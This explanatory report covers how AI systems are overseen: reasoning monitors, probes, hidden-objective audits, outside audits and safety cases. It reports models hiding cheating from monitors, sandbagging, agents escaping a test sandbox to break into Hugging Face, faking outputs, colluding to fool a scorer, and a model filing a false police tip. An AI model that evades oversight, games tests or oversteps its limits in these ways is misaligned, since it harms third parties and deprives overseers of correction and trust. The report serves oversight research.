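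OpenAI expects the trend to continue. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better initial training and some design changes help models reason without writing, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can improve models' control over what they write. News reports suggested that Astra has a "looped" design, which would let it run information through the same layers repeatedly instead of writing it down. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

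Korbak and colleagues had advised developers to weigh monitorability when deciding whether to release a model, and suggested going back to an earlier version if training made monitorability worse. OpenAI disclosed that Astra's monitorability had declined and released the model anyway. TNW (2026) points out that people on both sides of the ensuing argument had co-written the position paper. One was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" started by confused reporting.

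Some of the damage may be repairable. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning makes its output easier to predict. For each question, the model produces several pairs of reasoning and output. Leaving aside a correction for length, the reward for one pair is

log p(output | question, its own reasoning) − log(average p(output | question, each reasoning in the group)).

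If an output has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning and 0.2 on average across the group, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. Vague reasoning that would fit any output gets no reward. One experiment started with a small model that cheated on programming tests and had learned to hide this from a monitor, which caught only 1.4% of the cheating. After the new training, the monitor caught 37.4%, and its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The monitor still missed most of the cheating, however, and nobody has shown that the method would work on a model like Astra, which can do so much without writing anything down.

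### Probes and features

The other place to look is the network's activity, which is a list of thousands of numbers at each layer. In a simplified example, the list has only two numbers, and the bank wants to know whether its agent is telling customers something false when it has the information to know that it's false.

To build a *probe*, a simple detector for one chosen property, the bank's engineers could ask the agent to answer 500 questions truthfully and then falsely, recording its activity each time. Suppose its activity averages (1, 4) for true answers and (5, 2) for false ones. Subtracting the first from the second gives a direction, (4, −2). To score a new answer, the engineers multiply its two numbers by 4 and −2 and add the results. The average true answer scores −4 and the average false one scores 16, so they put the cut-off halfway, at 6. If the agent then tells a customer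 that a fee is compulsory, and its activity is (4, 1), the score is 14, which is above the cut-off, so the probe flags the answer as false.

The engineers then need to test the probe on new examples, because it may have learned the wrong thing. For example, it might detect that somebody asked the agent to lie, but miss lies the agent tells unprompted. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the network. To find out whether the agent uses that information, the engineers can add or subtract the direction while the agent runs, a technique called steering, and see whether its behaviour changes.

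A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. Feature-based methods try to list the concepts in the network's activity without choosing them in advance. The difficulty is that a network represents many more concepts than it has numbers, so each number plays a part in many concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that researchers train to separate them. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each piece of activity x from as few of them as possible. In a standard version, training minimises

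‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

where dᵢ is a feature, fᵢ ≥ 0 is how strongly it is active, and λ (lambda) sets the penalty for using many features at once. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction.

In the bank's case, the autoencoder might rebuild (4, 1) as (1, 1) + (3, 0), with every other feature at zero. The engineers then search for the texts that activate each feature most. If (1, 1) responds to apologies and (3, 0) to people withholding information, they have learned something they weren't looking for. But these labels are guesses, and the reconstruction is never perfect, so it may leave out the concept that matters. Sparse autoencoders are still used, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool.

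Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its internal activity into ordinary text, a method it calls natural language autoencoders. Apollo Research reports that these translations showed signs of test awareness 16% of the time when the model had written nothing of the kind. An AI model produces the translations and they could be wrong, so a striking passage needs checking by other means, such as steering.

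### Four teams and a hidden objective

The best-known test of these methods on a planted problem is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). The researchers first trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, which automatically score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and not to reveal that it was doing so. The resulting model tried to get high scores from a flawed reward model, even where this made its answers worse for the user, and it also exploited flaws it had not been trained to exploit.

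Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with it, without knowing what the researchers had done. Three teams had the model's weights and training data. All three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke the model into odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

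The successful teams also had the training data, which contained the documents used to plant the objective, so their success may not be due to the methods that look inside the model. An objective that arose by accident would probably leave no such documents. The trial also involved only one model, so it can't show how often auditors would catch a hidden objective in general. In the later sandbagging contest that Taylor and colleagues ran at AISI, the blue team misjudged most of the models despite having access to their internal activity.

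Benchmarks that include many models with planted behaviours give a better idea of how often these methods work. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, that it does not reveal when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools. Tools for inspecting the network sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent the model varied prompts and returned its replies. Some tools that performed well on their own did not help the agent, perhaps because it still had to decide what to do with their results.

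"Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur", a January 2026 report on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, addressed the narrower question of whether Anthropic's own checks before release would catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly. It concluded that they can, but open sabotage should be the easiest kind to catch.

Developers already use such evidence when they release models. Anthropic's experiments with suppressing test awareness are one example, and OpenAI describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments for a system's safety. But officials would find it hard to compare one company's evidence with another's. Davies and Bearman propose five indicators for developers to publish, including how faithful the reasoning is and how much it improves detection. The three leading American developers each report some of these, but none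 reports all five, and their methods differ.

### When inspectors find nothing

A developer may eventually want to argue that a model is safe because an inspection of its internals found nothing wrong. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the inspection was to find a problem if there was one. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the inspection never raises a false alarm. If the inspection catches 80% of hidden objectives, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2%. If it catches only 20%, the chance falls only to about 8%.

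Nobody knows how often inspectors find problems that arise naturally. A probe for lying won't flag a dangerous claim that the model represents as true, and a search through a dictionary of features will miss any concept the dictionary lacks. Inspectors can estimate their success rate on problems they plant themselves, but applying that rate to natural problems assumes that these are as easy to find. *AuditBench* gives some reason to doubt this, because success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Behaviours planted by training on invented documents, as in the experiment by Marks and colleagues, were easier to find than those planted by training on examples of the behaviour. A fault that develops over months of ordinary training might be harder still to find, or it might be easier because nobody has trained the model to conceal it.

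The optimists' best argument rests on future improvements in inspection. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says developers can now discover a jailbreak only by trying inputs until one works. If they could see inside a model well enough, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and establish what dangerous knowledge the model has. They would then rely much less on tests that cover only a few thousand of a practically unlimited number of inputs. Apollo Research adds that training can change what a model writes more easily than it can hide a signal in the network's activity.

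Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which tries to work out how networks compute their answers. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) doubts that current research will produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems, whether by looking inside them or by testing their behaviour. Interpretability methods make errors, researchers have no ground truth to check them against, and it is hard to prove that deception is absent. Nanda still wants the work to continue, as one layer of defence among several. Layers add the most protection when they fail in different cases, and a probe may well find a thought that a model never writes down.

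In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described how his team has since stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and turned to methods that researchers can check against concrete tasks on current models. One reason was Anthropic's work on test awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

A suspicious finding is much easier to use than a clean one, because engineers can test it. If they suppress a feature that seems to represent a hidden aim and the bad behaviour stops, they have good evidence that the feature was helping to cause it. A clean finding needs a track record to support it, so a developer that reports one could also publish how many planted problems the same inspectors had caught and missed with the same tools, and how often they had reported a problem in a model that had none.

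## Outside audits: access, independence and investigation

A developer that reports how many planted problems its inspectors caught is still assessing itself, so readers have to trust that it left no bad trials out. The bank's directors wouldn't lend to a business without an outside audit of its accounts, and they may well want the same protection before they let an AI agent answer their customers.

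An outside testing firm that has access only to an AI agent can measure how often it leaks information. Finding out whether the developer hid a worse earlier result requires an audit, with access to the developer's records and staff.

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as outsiders using deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to judge its systems and practices against the relevant standards. In most outside assessments today, the assessors lack that access and work from published documents and the public product. METR, which many people take for an auditor, wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything.

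The proposal covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction. It also covers the whole company, because a model that passes every test can still do harm if a thief copies its weights or if the company is careless in using it internally.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report no serious problems even if one checked much more than the other. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference visible.

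| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, and a good deal of trust in the company | Conclusions mainly about one system | Best existing practice, and the proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less trust in the company's statements | A broader view of risk across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
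| AAL-3 | Access across the company's systems and processes, with few assumptions | Higher confidence about the company as a whole | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to expose serious deception | A finding that the company did not materially deceive the auditor | Not yet feasible |

Auditors get more access at higher levels. This access can include the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, the documents behind safety decisions, and interviews with staff.

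Suppose the developer of the bank's agent says it tested the version now in use and found no leaks. An AAL-1 auditor might repeat the tests and accept the developer's word about which version is in use. An AAL-2 auditor might check the version against the developer's internal records. An AAL-4 auditor would have to establish that nobody had doctored those records, which is much harder when the developer owns the computers that hold them.

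Because AI systems change often, Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to expire when those conditions no longer apply. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as how the company makes decisions. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review, and software would monitor for smaller changes in between.

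### What evaluators get today

For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR received access to the finished model and to a version without its guardrails, both through OpenAI's servers. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, gave it a guide to setting up the coding software, and updated its answers to a questionnaire. This access is generous by current standards, but it did not include the model's weights or training records, so METR could not have used most methods that look inside a model.

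An evaluator who works through a developer's servers can also test only as fast as the developer allows. Suppose the developer allows one million tokens a minute for three days, the time Apollo Research had to test GPT-6 Astra. The evaluator could then complete 43 runs of 100 million tokens each, the length AISI has used on its cyber ranges. Even if none of the 43 runs showed a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%, by the rule of three.

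More time would help only if auditors had the staff to use it. METR's website lists fewer than 30 technical staff, and they cover several of the world's richest companies. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes someone at METR who calls it and similar organisations "woefully under-resourced". They struggle to build tests fast enough, to answer developers' safety claims, and to run all the assessments that companies and governments request. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, adds that the best independent groups depend on whatever access they can negotiate.

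### Who pays, who selects and who may publish

An evaluator can be independent in some respects and not in others, depending on who pays it, who selects it and sets its task, and who decides what it may publish. METR's funding is highly independent. According to METR, it is funded by donations, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. However, it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies it assesses.

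Selection is weaker, because METR can assess an unreleased model only if the developer invites it. Publication is weaker still. In a note to its Sol evaluation, METR disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. The two sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

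There is no reason to doubt METR's account. But a reader of some future evaluation could not tell from the approved text whether the developer had removed the most worrying paragraph.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when safety checks depend on the company being checked. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' own engineers do much of its certification work because it lacks the staff to do it all. Boeing gave the MAX new software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor, and made the software much more powerful during development. Faulty readings activated it on two flights, which crashed, killing 346 people. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the software to assess it independently.

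Boeing employed the engineers who acted for the FAA and selected them under the agency's supervision. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that 39% of respondents to a 2016 internal Boeing survey had felt undue pressure. It also found that some of these engineers knew of a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and called the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

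| | Boeing engineers acting for the FAA | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Boeing | Donors, with free model use from developers |
| Who selects | Boeing, under FAA supervision | OpenAI, by invitation |
| Who controls what outsiders learn | In practice, largely Boeing | METR, subject to OpenAI's approval |
| Access | Design data, test results and colleagues | The model's answers and reasoning, and what OpenAI chose to share |

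Boeing's engineers could see almost everything, but they had reasons to keep quiet. METR has little reason to do so, but it has much less access. Putting more checkers on the developers' payroll would solve the access problem, but it would give those checkers the same reasons to keep quiet that Boeing's engineers had.

Brundage and colleagues propose several protections for auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that a company couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between audit firms and developers. A separate body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as an American oversight board does for public companies' accountants. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor, though accountants have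 long worked under that arrangement.

### Four companies from the inside

In May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which came much closer to an audit. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

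METR divided the problem into what the agents could do, whether they would try, and whether anyone would stop them. It assessed ability using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's own infrastructure) and the companies' accounts of their work. Agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do.

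METR judged whether agents would try mainly from their past behavior, using 44 incidents gathered from public reports, private disclosures by the companies and its own tests. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a commentary by a group that wants mandatory assessments, describes several. One agent built an exploit that would erase itself after use. Another faked a screenshot of a working web app to show that it had finished its task. A third accidentally saw the right answer to a problem and widened its margin of error so that its answer wouldn't look suspiciously precise. On the hardest tasks, 16% of the successful runs involved cheating.

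The 44 incidents can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen, because nobody outside the companies knows how many millions of runs they came from, and the companies decided which private incidents to report. The incidents do show that agents sometimes take deceptive steps to finish a hard task or to appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain lasting power.

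The monitoring caught many incidents, but the METR researcher who played a rogue model inside Anthropic called jailbreaking the monitor "a reliable, easy to implement single point of failure". Secure AI Now also notes that agents often had permissions similar to those of human employees, and that METR knew of no company with strict rules on human oversight of the agents' actions.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

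METR argues that assessing a company at regular intervals is a better way to study this danger than assessing one model when it is released. A company may use its best model internally for months before selling it, and some models never go on sale. An agent could therefore deliberately interfere with the company's research before any release-day assessment. An assessor who looks at the whole company can also weigh the model's faults against the monitors and permissions around it, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

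METR's exercise arguably went beyond AAL-1, but the companies had volunteered. Secure AI Now says they had no right to approve the final report, but they could redact their own appendices and withdraw without any public record that they had taken part. A company with alarming results could therefore have left the exercise without the public knowing. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, which ran from August to October 2026.

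### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it had no plans to release. It had left off the safeguards that its public products use, as is usual in capability tests, and had put the agents in an environment without direct access to the internet (OpenAI, 2026). The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in software there, then broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, to look for solutions to the test.

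OpenAI had had several warnings. According to its technical report, agents had been leaving each other messages in a shared software store since May, and an OpenAI team saw some of this around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the hacking test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken control of the software store. Staff took the store offline, made repairs, and resumed testing two days later.

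The agents reached the internet again on 8 July and got into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

METR published its evaluation of Sol on 26 June and counted OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use as a reassuring sign. On the same day, agents in one of OpenAI's hacking tests took control of the software store. METR can hardly be blamed for missing this, since OpenAI says that even the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages until later. But an evaluator who relies on a company's reports can't learn what the company itself hasn't understood, whereas someone with access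 to the raw logs might have recognised what was happening.

A rule requiring approval before release would not have helped either, since the research model did most of the damage and was never up for release. Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) made the related complaint that OpenAI had built the environment, chosen the agents' objectives and controlled the safeguards, with no enforceable standard governing any of it. The letter was sent eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, before lawmakers had held a hearing.

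### Six days on site

OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. According to the report's opening, which beSpacific (2026) reprinted, two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI had planned for two days and invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate.

The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the raw chain of thought. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that around 1,200 agents had used the message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within about four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. But they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would disqualify answers obtained by cheating, so they spent days trying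 to fool it. They most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked, though some wanted solutions to particular tasks or shared passwords and equipment. The agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people.

This goes well beyond OpenAI's first statement, which established only that the models were extremely focused on solving the test. It also suggests a remedy, because the investigators estimated that 30 to 40% of the target programs could not be broken in the intended way, which left many agents with an impossible task and an obvious incentive to cheat.

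The investigators' agreement with OpenAI left out a great deal:

- the agents' earlier activity in training, and their attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the security breach extended
- whether OpenAI's own inquiry and planned repairs were adequate

The investigators also could not query the research model, which accounted for roughly 95% of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers had no access either. The investigators could read what the model had written but could not rerun it with one detail changed to see whether it behaved differently.

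The three investigators also had little time, about eight minutes per transcript if they all worked ten hours on each of the six days. They relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, even though Sol had taken part in the attack. This cost OpenAI about $400,000 at list prices. In one case, an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively, and another analyst then understated the behaviour further. The investigators found no evidence that either did so deliberately. The transcripts also needed checking, because agents had faked command output in more than 7% of them. The fakes were easy to spot, and Greenblatt reports no sign that the agents had managed to alter the original records.

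Commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about the value of *Brief independent investigation*. One refused to call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite the same people next time. This commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Others thought a limited report was still much better than a company's account alone. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, and Greenblatt calls the access an excellent precedent.

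The report is good evidence about what the agents did and how they reasoned during one week, but it can't show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem, which is what a regulator would most want to know. It also didn't cover the question METR considers central. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate what motives led to the worst ones and how training produced those motives, ideally with independent researchers in charge.

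### Incidents in Anthropic's records

Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own transcripts and on 30 July disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during hacking tests. In August, while gathering records for the outside investigator METR, it found transcripts that the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

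Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures. An error had connected the tests to the internet, and the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic believed that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion despite strong evidence against it. When researchers made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, it mostly carried on, stopping only when the proof was unambiguous. In a later trial, its reasoning misled one of Anthropic's newer monitors. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had produced no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

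The company deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but its first explanation, which was also the more comfortable one, stood for six weeks. Anthropic has since agreed to an investigation by METR on far better terms than OpenAI's. METR gets eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. It also gets transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interviews with staff who are allowed to share confidential information.

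Outside testers can cause harm too. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, which was its normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer runs its cyber tests that way. An auditor with deep access to a powerful model needs containment as good as the developer's, and probably better than either had in July.

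On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a set of milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company reports that Claude had exploited a basic software flaw on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions on data and browsing. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal, and it briefed the White House and told each agency.

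Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It submitted a form saying that it might have information about a killing. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October. They found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that no officer had received it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for the delay.

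The police could check Anthropic's account because they had their own copy of the form. For most of the other cases, the public has only the company's description. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons to keep the details from the public, but an auditor could have seen them and reported whether "minimal" was a fair description.

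### Why developers limit access

Developers have secrets to protect. An outsider who learns how a company trains its models could accidentally reveal information worth billions, and each extra copy of the weights is another target for thieves. A company would probably also disclose less if it expected every private disclosure to become public. METR accepts that companies may reasonably review reports for accidental leaks, and it values being able to hear technical details in confidence. It also sees an advantage in informal arrangements, because both sides can try out methods without the difficulties of formal oversight.

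Companies' need for secrecy is a better reason to control auditors' access than to refuse it. Companies already show sensitive information to accountants, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their networks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under strict confidentiality terms, while an AI system summarised the material that even they could not see. Such summaries would need careful checking, as the Hugging Face investigation found. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

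OpenAI's decision to lock away the research model is harder to judge. The model had just broken into another company, so it was sensible to keep it away from ordinary researchers. But air-crash investigators get to examine the wreckage, and METR might have been able to question the model safely in a secure room with no outside connection. One LessWrong commenter suspected that OpenAI was guarding research secrets, though nobody has shown this.

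There is also a case against making audits compulsory too soon. Few people can do the work, the standards barely exist, and Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditing could become box-ticking. A weak but officially approved audit might be worse than none if it persuaded the bank's directors to stop asking questions. Supporters of compulsory audits reply that the gaps in METR's first risk report, such as the right to withdraw silently, came from its voluntary terms, and that only a law can close them. Bills in Congress would require outside verification of the most powerful models.

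Voluntary access has grown. By late 2026, METR had also tested OpenAI's systems for monitoring its internal agents and assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Buyers could increase access further without waiting for new laws. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI for high-stakes work such as health care and defence, and the bank could put the same requirement in its contract.

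## Safety cases: turning evidence into an argument

After an audit, the bank's directors might have 5,000 clean test emails, a probe that found nothing and a folder of interview notes. They would still have to decide whether this evidence shows that the agent is safe enough to answer customers. A *safety case* sets out the reasoning for such a decision as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

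A safety case starts with a *claim*, such as "the agent will not disclose a customer's details to anyone else". The *context* specifies what the claim covers: this version of the agent, with access to these accounts, answering email for this bank until the end of the year. The *evidence* might include test results, logs and expert opinion. The *argument* connects the evidence to the claim, usually in several steps, because nobody can directly observe that an agent will never do something.

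*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) relies mainly on two kinds of step. *Decomposition* splits a claim into smaller ones, for example one about accidental leaks and one about leaks that an attacker provokes. *Substitution* replaces a claim that testers can't check with a similar one that they can, as when 5,000 test emails stand in for next year's real ones. Both steps add an assumption, the first that the list of smaller claims is complete and the second that the test emails resemble the real ones.

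A *defeater* is a reason why the argument might fail even if the evidence is accurate. For example, if the agent can recognise test emails, its clean record is accurate but doesn't support the claim. A good safety case lists the known defeaters, each with an answer or an admission that none has been found.

### From reactors to language models

The British nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases formally, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The offshore oil industry adopted them after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and the railways did so in the 1990s. Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, wanted each operator to show the regulator that its own platform was safe, instead of merely following general rules. In a safety case, the operator has to explain its hazards and what it does about them, and the regulator looks for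 flaws in the explanation. The operator has to keep the safety case up to date until it shuts the plant down.

Safety cases appeal to people who work on AI because nobody has written detailed technical rules for frontier systems that would stay valid for long, and developers know far more about their models than officials do. But the approach works only if the regulator has staff who can find the flaws in a developer's argument.

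*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to catastrophic risks from AI. A developer first describes everything it plans to deploy, including monitoring software and human reviewers. It then replaces the claim that the system won't cause a catastrophe with specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers. Next, it defends its assumptions about the setting, examines each part of the system separately, and considers what the parts could do together. That last step would have mattered at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents in the hacking test helped one another through a shared message board.

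Goemans and colleagues, at AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published their template later in 2024. It covers only cyberattacks, and they did not think anyone could yet write a complete safety case for a frontier model.

### Which arguments survive greater ability

Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument. In an *inability* argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. In a *control* argument, the developer accepts that the system might be able to cause a catastrophe if left alone, but claims that monitoring and other restrictions would stop it. In a *trustworthiness* argument, the developer claims that the system reliably behaves well even though it could do great harm. In a *deference* argument, the developer relies on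 AI advisers that have earned trust and judge the system to be safe.

Inability arguments are the simplest and the first to stop working. Once a model can do the dangerous thing, the developer needs another argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) warns that the alternatives lack well-established methods, and that developers will come to depend on them just as the potential harm grows. Developers already depend on them for the risks of biological weapons and, since Astra, of hacking.

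Control arguments last longer, but they also weaken as models become more capable. The developer has to assume the model is trying as hard as it can to cause harm, and then have a red team show that the model would still fail. A more capable model will get past more of the safeguards.

Trustworthiness arguments don't require the model to be weak, so in principle they could hold however capable it becomes. But much of the evidence for them is good behaviour in tests, and newer models are better at recognising when they are being tested. Clymer and colleagues expect that the strongest of these arguments will need fundamental research advances. They rated 16 specific arguments across the four categories for practicality, strength and how well they would apply to very powerful systems, and none got the top rating on all three.

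Deference may be less far-fetched than it sounds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, already includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. But somebody would first have to show that the AI adviser was trustworthy.

### A model that can't help with a cyberattack

Suppose a developer wants to offer a model through its own servers for six months, and claims that the model can't give serious help with a cyberattack. Goemans and colleagues suggest that help is "serious" if it would let a technically minded person who is not a security expert find or exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity could. The safety case, simplified to four premises, might look like this.

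| Premise | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| **Threats:** the developer has identified the easiest ways in which the model could give serious help | Research on past attacks, checked by outside experts and a national cybersecurity agency | Some methods of attack are secret, and the model might make new ones possible |
| **Tasks:** a model that fails the chosen test tasks could not give that help | Trials in which non-experts and apprentices try the same tasks | The developer may have chosen tasks that its model is bad at |
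| **Score:** the model scored below the level of an apprentice | Test results, with an independent review of the transcripts | A fault in the scoring software may have recorded successes as failures |
| **Effort:** the testers got as much out of the model as an attacker could | Extra training, better tools and repeated attempts until the score stopped rising | The model may have underperformed on purpose, or a hostile state may have better training data |

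The premise about threats allows the developer to ignore harder attacks, because it assumes that a model that can't help with the easiest ones won't help with the rest. The premise about tasks allows the developer to test the model on puzzles instead of real power stations. The score shows that the model failed the puzzles, and the premise about effort rules out that it failed only because the testers handled it badly. The claim follows if, and only if, all four are true.

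The developer can answer some defeaters. An outside body could choose the tasks, and a second team could mark a sample of the transcripts by hand. The developer could set the pass mark well below the apprentice level to allow for attackers who are better than the testers. For new kinds of attack, Goemans and colleagues suggest monitoring the model after release, with a plan to take it offline in an emergency. Monitoring and withdrawal only work while the model stays on the developer's servers, and they admit that a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

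In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's findings about Astra have made that possibility harder to dismiss, so a developer writing this safety case would now have to train the model on correct answers and show that its score stayed low.

No developer could use this argument for GPT-6.2 Astra, because the model's results on AISI's hardest range make the premise about the score clearly false.

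### Four premises at 95%

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats every claim as simply true or false, whereas a real developer would be more confident in some than in others. Suppose that the developer is 95% confident in each of the four premises, and that they are independent. Its confidence that all four are true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

With 20 premises at 95% each, the figure would be 36%. To be 95% confident in all four premises together, the developer would need to be almost 99% confident in each.

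The 81% is the probability that all four premises hold, not the probability that the model is safe. The claim may be true even when a premise is false, because badly chosen tasks can ruin the argument without giving the model any new abilities. But in the other 19% of cases the argument gives no support, and the developer needs some other reason to think the model is safe. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the period of a deployment. Even if there were no risk when all four premises held, the developer could meet that target only if the chance of catastrophe when a premise was false were about 0.5% or less.

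The premises are also unlikely to be independent. A company in a hurry may choose easy tasks, test the model half-heartedly and barely read the transcripts. Shared errors like these raise the figure for the whole argument. If the four premises were always true or false together, the developer could be 95% confident that all four were true. The figure can't drop below 80% however the errors are related, because the chance that at least one premise is false is at most four times 5%, or 20%.

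Shared errors do more damage when a developer uses one argument to back up another. Suppose an inability argument and a control argument each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that both fail is 1% if they are independent, but it could be as high as 10% if the same cause can defeat both. For example, a model that can hide its abilities from testers may also be able to hide its actions from monitors.

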